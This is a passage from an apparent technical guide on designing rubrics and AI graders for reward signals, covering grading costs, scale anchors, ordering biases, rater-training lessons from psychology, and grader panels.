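| Weighted sum of groups of criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. With one overall score, the drop was 10.7 points (38%) smaller and coverage was higher. An overall score, unlike a weighted sum, can let one serious omission outweigh many minor successes.

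This result supports overall scores more than it supports joint calls. The grader read the criteria together, but it also gave an overall score instead of a weighted sum. If a grader returned twelve verdicts in one call and software added them up, easy points could still make up for the omission. Zhang and colleagues tested that arrangement, and it did slightly worse than separate calls.

The advantage also depended on the subject. In science, one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the study's method of rewriting criteria into groups. The researchers suggest that a long list of demanding scientific requirements overloads the grader. Builders who use an overall score still need separate verdicts on a sample of responses to check for grading errors.

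### What twelve criteria cost

For eight responses and twelve criteria, separate grading takes 96 calls and joint grading takes 8. The costs differ by much less than a factor of twelve, because the grader writes a verdict on every criterion either way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate grading needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek.

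Prompt caching, the discount for reusing the stored opening of an earlier prompt, explains part of this. Without caching, Luna's separate grading would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint grading. Gemini reported no cached text, so caching did not affect its ratio of 1.79.

The order of the prompt determines how much caching can save. The researchers' software put the criterion before the response, so calls for different criteria shared only the opening instructions, and the response was billed again in nearly every call to Luna. If the prompt gave the instructions first, then the question and response, and the criterion last, all twelve calls could share everything except the criterion.

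The estimate below assumes 1,500 tokens of instructions, 1,000 for the question and response, and 50 for each criterion. It also assumes 170 output tokens per criterion for separate grading and 115 for joint grading, close to Luna's averages in the study. Luna's prices in the study work out to about $0.20 per million tokens for input, $0.25 for storing input, $0.02 for reusing stored input and $1.20 for output. The last column covers 300 training steps with 64 prompts each.

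| Method | Cost per group of eight responses | Cost per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, no caching | 6.9 cents | $1,320 |
| Separate, instructions cached | 4.8 cents | $920 |
| Separate, instructions and response cached | 2.7 cents | $530 |
| Joint, no caching | 1.8 cents | $350 |
| Joint, instructions and rubric cached | 1.6 cents | $300 |

Separate grading costs 3.8 times as much as joint grading without caching, and 1.7 times as much with caching and the best prompt order for each method. To get that saving, the builder usually has to send one call per response first and wait for the provider to store the text before sending the other eleven. If all twelve start at once, the provider will charge full price for most of them.

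Without caching, longer responses widen the cost gap, because separate grading means paying for each response twelve times. Longer reasoning can narrow the gap, because output then makes up more of the cost under both methods. The assumed 115 output tokens may also be too low for a joint call with twelve criteria, since the study's rubrics averaged about five criteria.

Joint grading also loses more verdicts when a call fails. In the same study, nine failed calls to DeepSeek lost nine verdicts under separate grading, while five failed calls lost 24 under joint grading. In a pipeline like Bhattarai and colleagues', where an unreadable reply gets a reward of zero, a response would lose the credit for all twelve criteria because of one formatting error. The builder should retry the call and, if it fails again, leave the response out of the group.

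### When each choice is sound

A builder can compare the two methods on about 100 responses with trusted reference scores, including several responses to each prompt. With twelve criteria, grading every response twice with each method takes 2,600 calls and would cost about two dollars at Luna's prices without caching. The repeats show how many verdicts change by chance. The builder can compare the methods on accuracy for each criterion, the correlation between errors on different criteria, and the share of tied rewards among responses to the same prompt.

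Joint grading is sound if it does about as well as separate grading on all three measures. This is most likely with a strong grader, a short rubric, and a weighted sum in which no single verdict decides the reward. To reduce order effects, each response could be graded four times with the criteria in rotated orders. That would take 32 calls per group, a third of the 96 needed for separate grading, though each call would have to produce twelve verdicts.

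Grading each criterion in a separate call is safer for a small grader, particularly one that becomes more lenient when given the whole list. It also suits rubrics with conflicting criteria and rewards with gates, where halo can do more damage. The builder still has to test for halo, since separate calls don't remove all of it.

Some criteria only make sense together. For example, "The response explains the risks of the treatment it recommends" depends on which treatment the response recommends, which another criterion may already cover. The builder should either grade such criteria in the same call or rewrite each one to stand alone.

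A rubric can also combine the two methods. In the insulin example, cooling, packing and clarity could share one call, while the temperature limits get their own because an error there could harm the traveller. If two of twelve criteria are essential and get their own calls, grading takes 3 calls per response instead of 12.

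## Designing scales, anchors and checklists

A grader chooses each score from a scale that the builder wrote, whether it scores criteria together or separately. Psychologists spent decades redesigning the scales on appraisal forms to try to reduce halo and leniency. Their results were mostly disappointing, but some of their methods for writing scales are useful for AI graders, whose scores can change with details as small as the order of the levels.

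### Behaviourally anchored scales

The earliest appraisal forms used graphic scales. The rater marked a point on a line for a quality such as integrity, with only numbers or words like "average" as a guide. Two raters could agree about what an employee had done and still give different scores, because each had their own idea of "average".

In 1963 the psychologists Smith and Kendall introduced the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which puts examples of actual behaviour beside the points. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes these scales as usually having five to nine points and needing several groups of employees to develop. The classic procedure has three steps:

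1. People who know the job list the qualities that matter and write examples of good and bad work. One project on military officers collected more than 3,000 examples.
2. A second group receives the examples without labels and assigns each one to a quality. The developers drop any example that the group can't agree on.
3. Judges rate how good each remaining example is. The developers keep the examples that get similar ratings and place each at its average.

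The second step is the most useful for a rubric. If half the group assigned the example "keep the pens in an insulated bag in your hand luggage" to cooling and the other half to packing, using it as an anchor would make the two criteria overlap, so it shouldn't be used for either.

Anchors can also distort ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people rated videotaped lectures on scales whose anchors described behavior that appeared on the tapes but wasn't typical of the lecturer. The ratings moved towards those anchors, whether people read the scales before or after watching. The researchers concluded that the anchors probably affected what people recalled, not what they noticed. An AI grader has the whole response in its prompt, so recall matters less, but one sentence that closely matches an anchor could still outweigh the rest of the response.

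Labels without examples can also inflate ratings. *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters* found that the usual sets of labels were more negative than people believed, which pushed ratings towards the top of the scale. For instance, if "average" sounds like criticism, a rater may call ordinary work "good".

### What comparisons of formats found

By 1980 researchers had tried many rating formats. One, the mixed standard scale, lists above-average, average and below-average examples of each quality in random order. The rater marks the employee as better than, equal to or worse than each example, and someone else calculates the score.

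Landy and Farr reviewed this research in 1980, and Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts that they found no unequivocal evidence for any one format and called for a moratorium on format research. The police study by Downey, Lahey and Saal shows why it was hard to identify a best format, since the format that did better depended on which halo index was used.

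Behavioural examples may have helped so little because of how supervisors remember their staff. According to the National Research Council, some psychologists think supervisors turn what they see into general judgments, such as "competent", and remember those. When supervisors then have to rate specific behaviour, they may reconstruct it from the judgment. This explanation doesn't apply to a grader that can reread the response, so anchors might help an AI grader more than they helped supervisors.

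The case against new formats also relies almost entirely on rating "errors" such as halo and leniency, as Gorman (2021) points out. Murphy and Balzer had found that these errors are poor indicators of rating quality, so the early comparisons provide little evidence about whether anchored scales make scores more accurate. Landy himself declared the moratorium over in 2009.

### When the grid itself looks like halo

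Most rubrics are grids in which every criterion has the same number of levels. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) argue that this design can produce what looks like halo even if the raters are not at fault. They studied a rubric for narrative writing in a statewide test in Western Australia. Raters using it tended to give a story the same score on every criterion.

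They propose two causes. The first is that criteria differ in how many levels raters can distinguish. If raters can recognise only three levels of paragraphing, a six-level scale forces them to invent distinctions, and they may fall back on their overall view of the story. If a scale has too few levels, raters can't record differences they do see.

The second cause is that the descriptions overlap. In the original rubric, level 2 for "form of writing" required a beginning and a complication, while level 2 for "text organisation" required two or more connected ideas. A story that met the first description would almost always meet the second.

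Humphry and Heldsinger then wrote a new rubric based on differences they had seen in students' writing. According to Suskie (2023), it had seven levels for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The apparent halo fell substantially. Because the redesign changed both the descriptions and the number of levels, we can't tell which change mattered more.

AI graders often use the same 1-to-5 or 0-to-10 scale for every criterion, so some of their apparent halo could come from the rubric. Rubric designers can give each criterion only as many levels as they can describe distinctly. If every scale starts at 0, dividing each score by the highest score on its scale stops a seven-level criterion from counting for more than a three-level one.

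### The order of the levels

The prompt also has to list the levels in some order. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues rotated the levels of a five-point scale as they had rotated criteria. Each score appeared equally often in each position, so a grader with no preference for any position would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows results for three of the six graders.

| Grader | First place, HANNA | Last place, HANNA | First place, SummEval | Last place, SummEval |
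|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. If the prompt lists the levels from 1 to 5, a bias toward the first option lowers scores and a bias toward the last raises them. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 reverses both effects.

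The order also affected which response ranked first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt by their average score over ten orders, and again by their average over ten readings in the usual order. The top-ranked response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since repeating one order gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, which can leave several responses tied for first.

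For five of the six graders, the preference was weakest on scales with three or five levels and strongest on scales with two or nine. Builders who use yes-or-no criteria should therefore check whether verdicts change when the prompt lists "not met" before "met".

To compare prompts, Xu and colleagues modelled how strongly a grader favours each option:

uᵢₗₛ = γᵢₗ + βₗ + αₛ

Here γᵢₗ is how well level l describes response i, βₗ is the grader's general preference for that score, and αₛ is its preference for place s in the list. The standard deviation of αₛ across places measures the bias. They tested six prompts:

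| Prompt | Bias relative to the usual list |
|---|---|
| Usual list of levels | 1.00 |
| Same descriptions in prose | 1.21 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Second scoring after seeing the first score | 0.94 |
| Step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Worked examples at both ends of the scale | 0.66 |

With the usual list, the standard deviation was 0.377. Putting an option in a position one standard deviation above average therefore multiplied its odds of being chosen by e^0.377, or about 1.46. Worked examples reduced this to about 1.28, but most of the bias remained. Raising the temperature did not reduce the bias, and extra reasoning had inconsistent effects.

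Averaging over several orders is the more reliable remedy. Repeating one order ten times improved agreement with human ratings only 8% as much as using ten different orders.

### Labels and the direction of the scale

Changing a scale's labels can change the scores a judge gives, even if the description of each level stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings, letters changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and Roman numerals changed 17%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 31% and 33%.

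Changing the score labels hardly affected GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores, which was .567 with ordinary numbers, .563 with letters and .575 with Roman numerals. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as letters or a list that starts with the highest score, but the benefits were inconsistent. Starting with the highest score raised Qwen3-8B's correlation from .509 to .522 on BiGGen Bench and lowered it from .504 to .489 on another dataset. A builder should test such a format on their own responses before adopting it.

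Some of the changed scores may be due to chance. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, allowed for this when they reversed a scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, then calculated:

excess disagreement = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

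On SummEval, reversing the scale reduced agreement between runs by about 17 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Agreement between normal and reversed runs was similar for the two models, at about 81% and 82%, but agreement between repeated runs with nothing changed was 98% for Gemma and only 86% for GPT-5.4.

Seven graders on five benchmarks gave 35 such comparisons. The excess disagreement was positive in 34 and above two percentage points in 30. It tended to be smaller for criteria that a grader can check against a source, such as factual consistency, than for coherence or relevance. The pattern had exceptions, and safety was among the most affected criteria.

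Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons and accuracy on pairs of responses in 17 of 21. The baseline was a single normal run, so part of the gain could come just from having two scores.

When a criterion describes a fault, a high score means a worse response. In the 0-to-10 format that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, a 10 on "advises packing insulin in checked luggage" means that the response contains that bad advice. A grader that associates high numbers with quality might give a good response a high score on this criterion, and the criterion's negative weight would then lower the response's reward.

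Graders can also miss a reversal in the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model reverse the meaning of medical criteria while the responses stayed the same. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because a response that never mentions the subject can fail both a criterion and its opposite. The grader and the model that reversed the criteria were also small and old, so the test is worth repeating with a current grader. Wording criteria about faults positively, as Gunjal and colleagues did, avoids the problem of reversed scales.

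### Score format and the place of the explanation

In Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, the benefits of graded scores and of giving the verdict first depended on the grader. Graded scores beat yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight comparisons using the 20B grader, but only three of eight using the 3B grader.

The table averages the differences over the eight comparisons for each grader, in points out of 100.

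| Change | 3B grader | 20B grader |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes-or-no verdicts | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Verdict before the explanation instead of after it | +1.8 | less than +0.1 |
| Verdict with no explanation instead of after one | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Graded scores produced fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts and appeared more stable when Zhang and colleagues repeated the grading. But the stability measure favoured graded scores, because it counted a change from 6 to 7 as 90% agreement and a changed yes-or-no verdict as no agreement.

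The small grader did better when it gave the verdict first, which fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion about mistaken explanations. It also produced more tied rewards in every setting with this order, so fewer ties can't explain the gain. The grader became more lenient too, accepting more of both the criteria that responses met and those they didn't.

The advantage was less certain in a test where the policy and grader had 7 billion parameters each. Giving the verdict first scored higher in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.9 points, and lower in the fourth, by 3.5. A sensible starting point is to use graded scores with a strong grader and to put the verdict first with a small one. If the explanation comes second, auditors should remember that the grader may be justifying a score it has already given.

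### Reference answers and removing the rubric

A builder can also show the grader a reference answer with its score. Li and colleagues began their study after noticing that adding one 4-point reference answer to a grading prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, a reference answer worth 1 to 4 points tended to pull scores towards its own score. One worth the full 5 points gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human ratings, although it changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores.

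Giving a grader only a partial-credit example is therefore risky. Xu and colleagues' worked examples covered both ends of the scale, which lets a grader compare an answer with both a high-scoring and a low-scoring one. A full-mark example also supplies facts that the grader might not know.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much of a rubric's value comes from those facts. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions.

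| What the grader received | Agreement between graders (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | .880 |
| Official answer only | .888 |
| Neither | .628 |

Removing the criteria and levels raised scores by only 1.6% of full marks. Removing the official answer as well raised them by 7.4%, so the graders became more lenient as well as less consistent. They could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores between answers fell to about a third of its original size.

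The result applies best to questions with a known answer. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, and the graders gave all six models nearly the same score on these, even with the full rubric. Lin had no human scores to check whether the writing really was that similar. The study also measured only total scores, so it can't show whether criteria help a grader judge separate qualities.

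Criteria seemed to help in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training experiment, where a rubric based on the reference answer produced a better policy than the reference answer alone. When a trusted reference answer exists, it therefore makes sense to give the reward grader both the answer and a rubric.

### One vague criterion, rewritten twice

Suppose the insulin rubric includes the criterion "The response gives good advice on keeping insulin cool", scored from 0 to 10. The criterion doesn't define "good", so the grader's general impression of the response can easily influence the score.

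An anchored version could have four levels:

- **0:** The response names no workable cooling method, or gives advice that could freeze the insulin.
- **1:** It names a workable method, such as "take an evaporative cooling pouch".
- **2:** It also explains how to use the method, such as "soak the pouch in water, and again when it dries out".
- **3:** It also explains how to prevent freezing, such as "never let the pens touch an ice pack".

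A checklist would turn the same content into three yes-or-no items: the response names a workable method, explains how to use it, and explains how to prevent freezing. If the original criterion had a weight of 3, each item should have a weight of 1. Giving each item a weight of 3 would triple the criterion's influence on the reward.

The invented scores below assume that the grader follows the scale and checklist literally.

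| Cooling advice in the response | Vague criterion (0–10) | Anchored scale (0–3) | Checklist (items met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to use a pouch and prevent freezing | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives three polished paragraphs on heat damage, then "bring a cooling pouch" | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns against freezing but names no cooling method | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the same advice as the first, then "leave the pens in the freezer overnight" | 6 | 0 | 3 |
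| Gives the same advice as the first to someone visiting a humid coast, where evaporation cools poorly | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The polished but nearly empty answer passes under the vague criterion. The dangerous answer in the fourth row gets full marks on the checklist because it still meets all three items despite the freezer advice. A fault item that cancels the credit for the other items would fix this.

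The anchored scale catches the freezer advice but gives no credit for the warning in the third row, because a response must name a method before anything else counts. During training, a policy that had learned to give the warning but not yet to name a method would get no reward for the warning. The checklist gives credit for the parts in any order.

A grader could pass the answer for the humid coast under all three versions. The answer matches the example in the anchored scale almost word for word, and a grader that lacks knowledge of how evaporation works has no basis for marking it down. A reference answer written for that destination would help more than adding levels or items.

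A checklist suits content that is present or absent, such as a temperature limit, while an anchored scale suits qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. The builder can test either one with little effort using Smith and Kendall's sorting step. The builder writes about 20 short answers, removes their intended scores, and asks a few colleagues to match each answer to a level on the scale or to the checklist items it meets. If they disagree about an answer, the wording of the scale or checklist needs work before any grader uses it.

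## Which rater-training and calibration methods carry over

Redesigning the scales did little for human raters, so many psychologists tried to improve the raters instead. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted their programmes into four types:

- Rater-error training warns raters about halo, leniency and similar errors.
- Performance-dimension training explains the qualities they will be rating.
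- Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard, usually through practice on examples with known scores.
- Behavioural-observation training teaches raters to notice and record what a person does.

A rubric with clear definitions already serves the same purpose as performance-dimension training. A builder can imitate the other three types of training by adding a warning, scored examples or a request for quotations to the grading prompt.

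### Warning the rater

Early error training consisted of explaining halo and leniency to raters and telling them to avoid both. A 1975 workshop added practice and feedback, and its trainees still made fewer of these errors six months later. But *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three studies published before 1981 checked whether error training made ratings more accurate, and that none found it did.

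In Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), students rated videotaped actors who followed scripts. Training reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy. In Bernardin and Pence's 1980 experiment, trainees gave lower ratings on average, and their scores on different criteria were less correlated, so both leniency and halo seemed to have fallen. But their ratings were further from the target scores than those of untrained raters.

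Bernardin and Pence thought the trainees had learned a rule about what ratings should look like. Suppose an insulin answer deserves 8 for temperatures, 8 for cooling and 7 for clarity, and a rater gives exactly those scores. After error training, the rater might give 8, 5 and 6. These scores are lower and more varied, which looks like less leniency and less halo, but the average error has risen from 0 to 1.3 points. Pulakos found that error training could undo some of the benefit of accuracy training, since raters who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

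Warnings have worked better for AI graders in some tests. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on choosing the correct answer from a pair. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented research. The verbosity test examined a preference for longer answers. The researchers separately tried a warning that named the bias and a review in which the grader checked its first verdict for that bias, then decided again. The table shows how often each grader chose correctly.

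| Grader | Authority: no help | Warning | Review | Verbosity: no help | Warning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Across seven biases, the warning improved results in 13 of 21 comparisons and worsened them in 7, by at most 1.8 percentage points. The review improved results in 20 of the 21 but required extra calls.

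The authority test can't rule out the problem Bernardin and Pence found, because the citations were always in the wrong answer. A grader that rejected any answer with citations would have got every question right. To find out whether a warning makes a grader unfair to well-sourced answers, a builder also needs pairs in which the better answer has the citations.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, looked for this kind of side effect. They used five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to strict instructions to ignore citations and declare a tie when the content was equivalent. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs whose content was the same. The stricter prompts removed the bias.

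Stricter prompts also made graders worse at telling answers apart. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. As the prompts became stricter, graders began to call such pairs ties, sometimes well before the strictest prompt. They still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test using only right and wrong answers would have missed the decline.

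Removing the citations worked better than telling the grader to ignore them. One call rewrote both answers without citations or source labels, and a second call compared the rewrites. This restored the graders' accuracy in picking the better answer to between 96.5% and 100%. A builder can do the same before grading cooling advice, but should keep the original text for any criterion about sources.

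People may value the feature being removed, so this is also worth checking. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two people compare 30 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI graders preferred it 73–97% of the time. This suggests that the graders' preference was mostly bias.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a warning about halo. The nearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose instruction to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. A warning about halo may be harder for a grader to act on because halo has no visible marker, such as a citation.

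### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as a replacement for error training. Their version had four steps:

1. Raters read the job description and discuss what the job requires.
2. They rate three written examples of outstanding, average and unsatisfactory work, and justify each rating.
3. The trainer gives the correct ratings and the reasons for them.
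4. The group discusses any differences.

Stamoulis describes six early tests, none of which followed the proposal exactly.

| Study | Length of training | Practice examples with feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardin and Pence (1980) | 45 minutes | 0 | Better than error training, no better than the control group |
| McIntyre, Smith and Hassett (1984) | 30 minutes | 1 | Better than error training and the control group |
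| Pulakos (1984) | 90 minutes | 2 | Better than error training and the control group |
| Pulakos (1986) | Similar to 1984 | 2 | Better than the control group when the training suited the rating task |
| Athey and McIntyre (1987) | 30 minutes | 1 | Better than the control group on one measure |
| Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) | 2 days | 2 | Slightly better |

The only programme without practice was the only one that did no better than a control group. However, the programmes differed in other ways, and in several studies only the frame-of-reference group received practice and feedback. Athey and McIntyre credited the standards and examples alone. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) used a stricter control group and found instead that practice ratings improved accuracy and feedback increased the effect. Teaching the standard made raters agree more with one another but did not add to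 their accuracy.

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is good overall. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training improves accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with expert scores on each criterion, was among the measures that improved most.

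Because that measure is a correlation, it ignores any constant offset, and some psychologists therefore reject it as a measure of accuracy. It is still useful for group-relative training, where a constant offset cancels out. In Stamoulis's own experiment, frame-of-reference training improved three of Cronbach's four kinds of accuracy but not elevation, the accuracy of a rater's overall average. A builder who gives a grader examples should therefore also check the grader's offset and correct it with a calibration set.

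Accuracy can also improve while halo appears to get worse. Hedge and Kavanagh's trained raters became slightly more accurate even though they varied their scores less across criteria, which would count as more halo on a halo index.

### Scored examples and fine-tuning

Few-shot calibration puts scored examples in the grading prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested it on students' answers to university chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had already graded on yes-or-no criteria. The examples balanced "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the grader wouldn't infer that one was more common. With five examples, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, as 54 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

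A second test used three examples, three graders and 480 verdicts on chatbot conversations. The examples raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but lowered it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each configuration ran only once, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so these small differences are weak evidence. The results suggest that examples won't make a poor grader accurate, since Llama was right only 19.4% of the time even with them. Stamoulis likewise found no evidence that training improved accuracy most for raters with unusual standards, the group Bernardin and Buckley designed it for.

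In frame-of-reference training, raters score practice examples and then learn where they went wrong. Showing a grader only the right verdicts omits both steps. A fuller version would have the grader score several practice answers, give it the expert's score and reasons after each, and then put the whole exchange at the start of every grading prompt. Caching would keep the extra computation low.

For the insulin rubric, some practice answers should be strong on temperatures and weak on cooling, and others the reverse. If every example is either good on every criterion or bad on every criterion, the grader gets no practice at telling the criteria apart. The examples should also balance high and low scores, because Temkit and Xie and Alanwar both found that earlier judgments in the prompt can change later ones.

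A builder who adds examples should measure halo, leniency and order effects again, using responses that don't appear in the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a restructured prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument.

Fine-tuning a grader on expert scores changes its weights, so the grader can learn from far more examples than a prompt can hold. On the chemistry answers, a small fine-tuned model from earlier research reached 86.8% accuracy, six points higher than Gemini with five examples. The researchers had trained it on most of the 1,240 graded answers, which covered the same four questions as the test, so the result may not carry over to a training run in which every prompt has its own rubric.

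*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a fine-tuned model with a broader purpose, Perplexity's Decider, a decision model that gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On essays by English learners, the better of Decider's two scoring methods matched the human score 51.0% of the time, almost as often as individual human raters matched the average of the others (51.4%). The three prompted graders matched the human score between 14.1% and 29.8% of the time.

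On a set of whole dialogues, the Decider was right at most 41.1% of the time, compared with 46.7% to 56.9% for the prompted graders. The researchers could not explain why it did well on the essays. About 85% of the Decider's training examples came from a public collection of labelled datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on expert scores.

Fine-tuning can also teach a grader the halo effect in experts' scores. The training set needs the same checks as a reward model's labels, and ideally different experts should score different criteria for the same response. SARA doesn't need experts, but it can't correct errors in the grader's separate verdicts.

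### Recording evidence before scoring

Managers sometimes keep a diary of what employees do so that they can base ratings on more than a general impression. In a 1977 study by Bernardin and Walter, students learned to record examples of their instructors' behaviour. The researchers attributed an increase in agreement between raters solely to the diaries, but agreement doesn't show that the ratings were right. Heneman tested observation training and error training on 87 supervisors and found no support for the predicted benefits of either. Because the supervisors already seemed motivated to rate accurately, Heneman suggested that training should concentrate on skill.

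An AI grader can keep something like a diary by quoting the relevant sentences before it gives a score, since quotations written afterward may only justify the score. For the cooling criterion, it might quote "take an evaporative pouch" and then note that there are no instructions for using the pouch. Software can check that each quotation appears in the response.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software prompts graders for a short explanation that cites evidence, but they didn't compare this with grading without an explanation. Soumik tested a related method, in which graders had to analyse both answers step by step before choosing. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 percentage points but produced no clear gain for any of the other four graders. In Zhang and colleagues' training experiments, small graders gave better rewards when they gave the verdict first.

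A grader can find the right evidence and still not use it. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its verdicts for authority bias, it often identified a citation as invented and the claim as false, yet still judged its verdict to be unbiased. The review corrected only 28 of its 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62.

Quotations are therefore easier to justify for auditing a grader than for making it more accurate. A builder can test both uses by grading about 100 responses with and without quotations, then comparing both sets of scores with reference scores.

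### Using several graders

Averaging is one of the oldest remedies for rating errors. Saal and colleagues cite a 1922 conclusion by Rugg that the average of several people's judgments is more accurate than one person's. This works best when the raters make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time:

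0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often AI graders repeat one another's mistakes. The test used the 12 most confident errors that Jev, another decision model, made on each of seven sets of material. Three prompted graders judged the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

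Graders would repeat some errors by chance, particularly if they were all too severe. To estimate how often, the researchers calculated how frequently each grader gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human score. By this estimate, 50.3% of verdicts would have repeated Jev's errors. For the Decider's errors, 86.5% of verdicts were repeats, against an expected 47.9%. Using more expensive models from the same three companies made little difference for Jev's errors, which 94.8% of verdicts repeated, against an expected 52.0%.

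Confident errors are an extreme sample, and some may not be errors. Six of the seven sets had several human raters per item, and those raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 items from those sets. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition was still 19 to 34 percentage points above the expected rate on six sets and about 9 points above it on the learner essays.

Panels gave little benefit in practice. In the same study, the median score of several graders was never clearly more accurate than the best grader's score. Rao and Callison-Burch's panel of Gemini, GPT and Llama was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone, though the panel's total scores were slightly closer to the reference scores. The panel was right less often partly because two of its three votes came from weaker graders.

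Asking the same model several times can help even less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Majority votes over repeated calls raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT's by 2.0 to 4.1. Sunkavalli found that one or two gradings were enough for a highly repeatable essay score, though a second trained rater was still more accurate on three of the four English essay sets.

Shared errors may come from conventions that the human raters knew and the rubric left out. Human raters gave one of the top two levels on 36.3% of the learner-essay scores, while no prompted grader did so on more than 4.2%. If the rubric doesn't specify how good a learner's essay must be to earn a top score, adding another grader with the same rubric won't supply that standard. Example essays for each level might, and the researchers suggest testing this.

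Before paying for a panel of graders, a builder can have each one score 100 responses that already have reference scores, then check how many errors the graders share. If they share most of them, the money is better spent on improving the rubric or paying experts to score examples.

### Differences between people and models

Some human rating errors have causes that an AI grader doesn't share. Tallarigo's *Rating Delay* points out that managers may rate work days, weeks or months after seeing it. A grader, by contrast, has the full response in its prompt. It is also unaffected by office politics, and if it starts a new call for each response, it is in the same state each time, whereas a human rater tires over a long day.

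It is less clear whether findings about distraction carry over to AI graders. In *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes* (2004), people who had to do another task at the same time rated less accurately. A model has no other task unless the builder gives it one, but small grading models can do worse when they score a whole rubric in one call.

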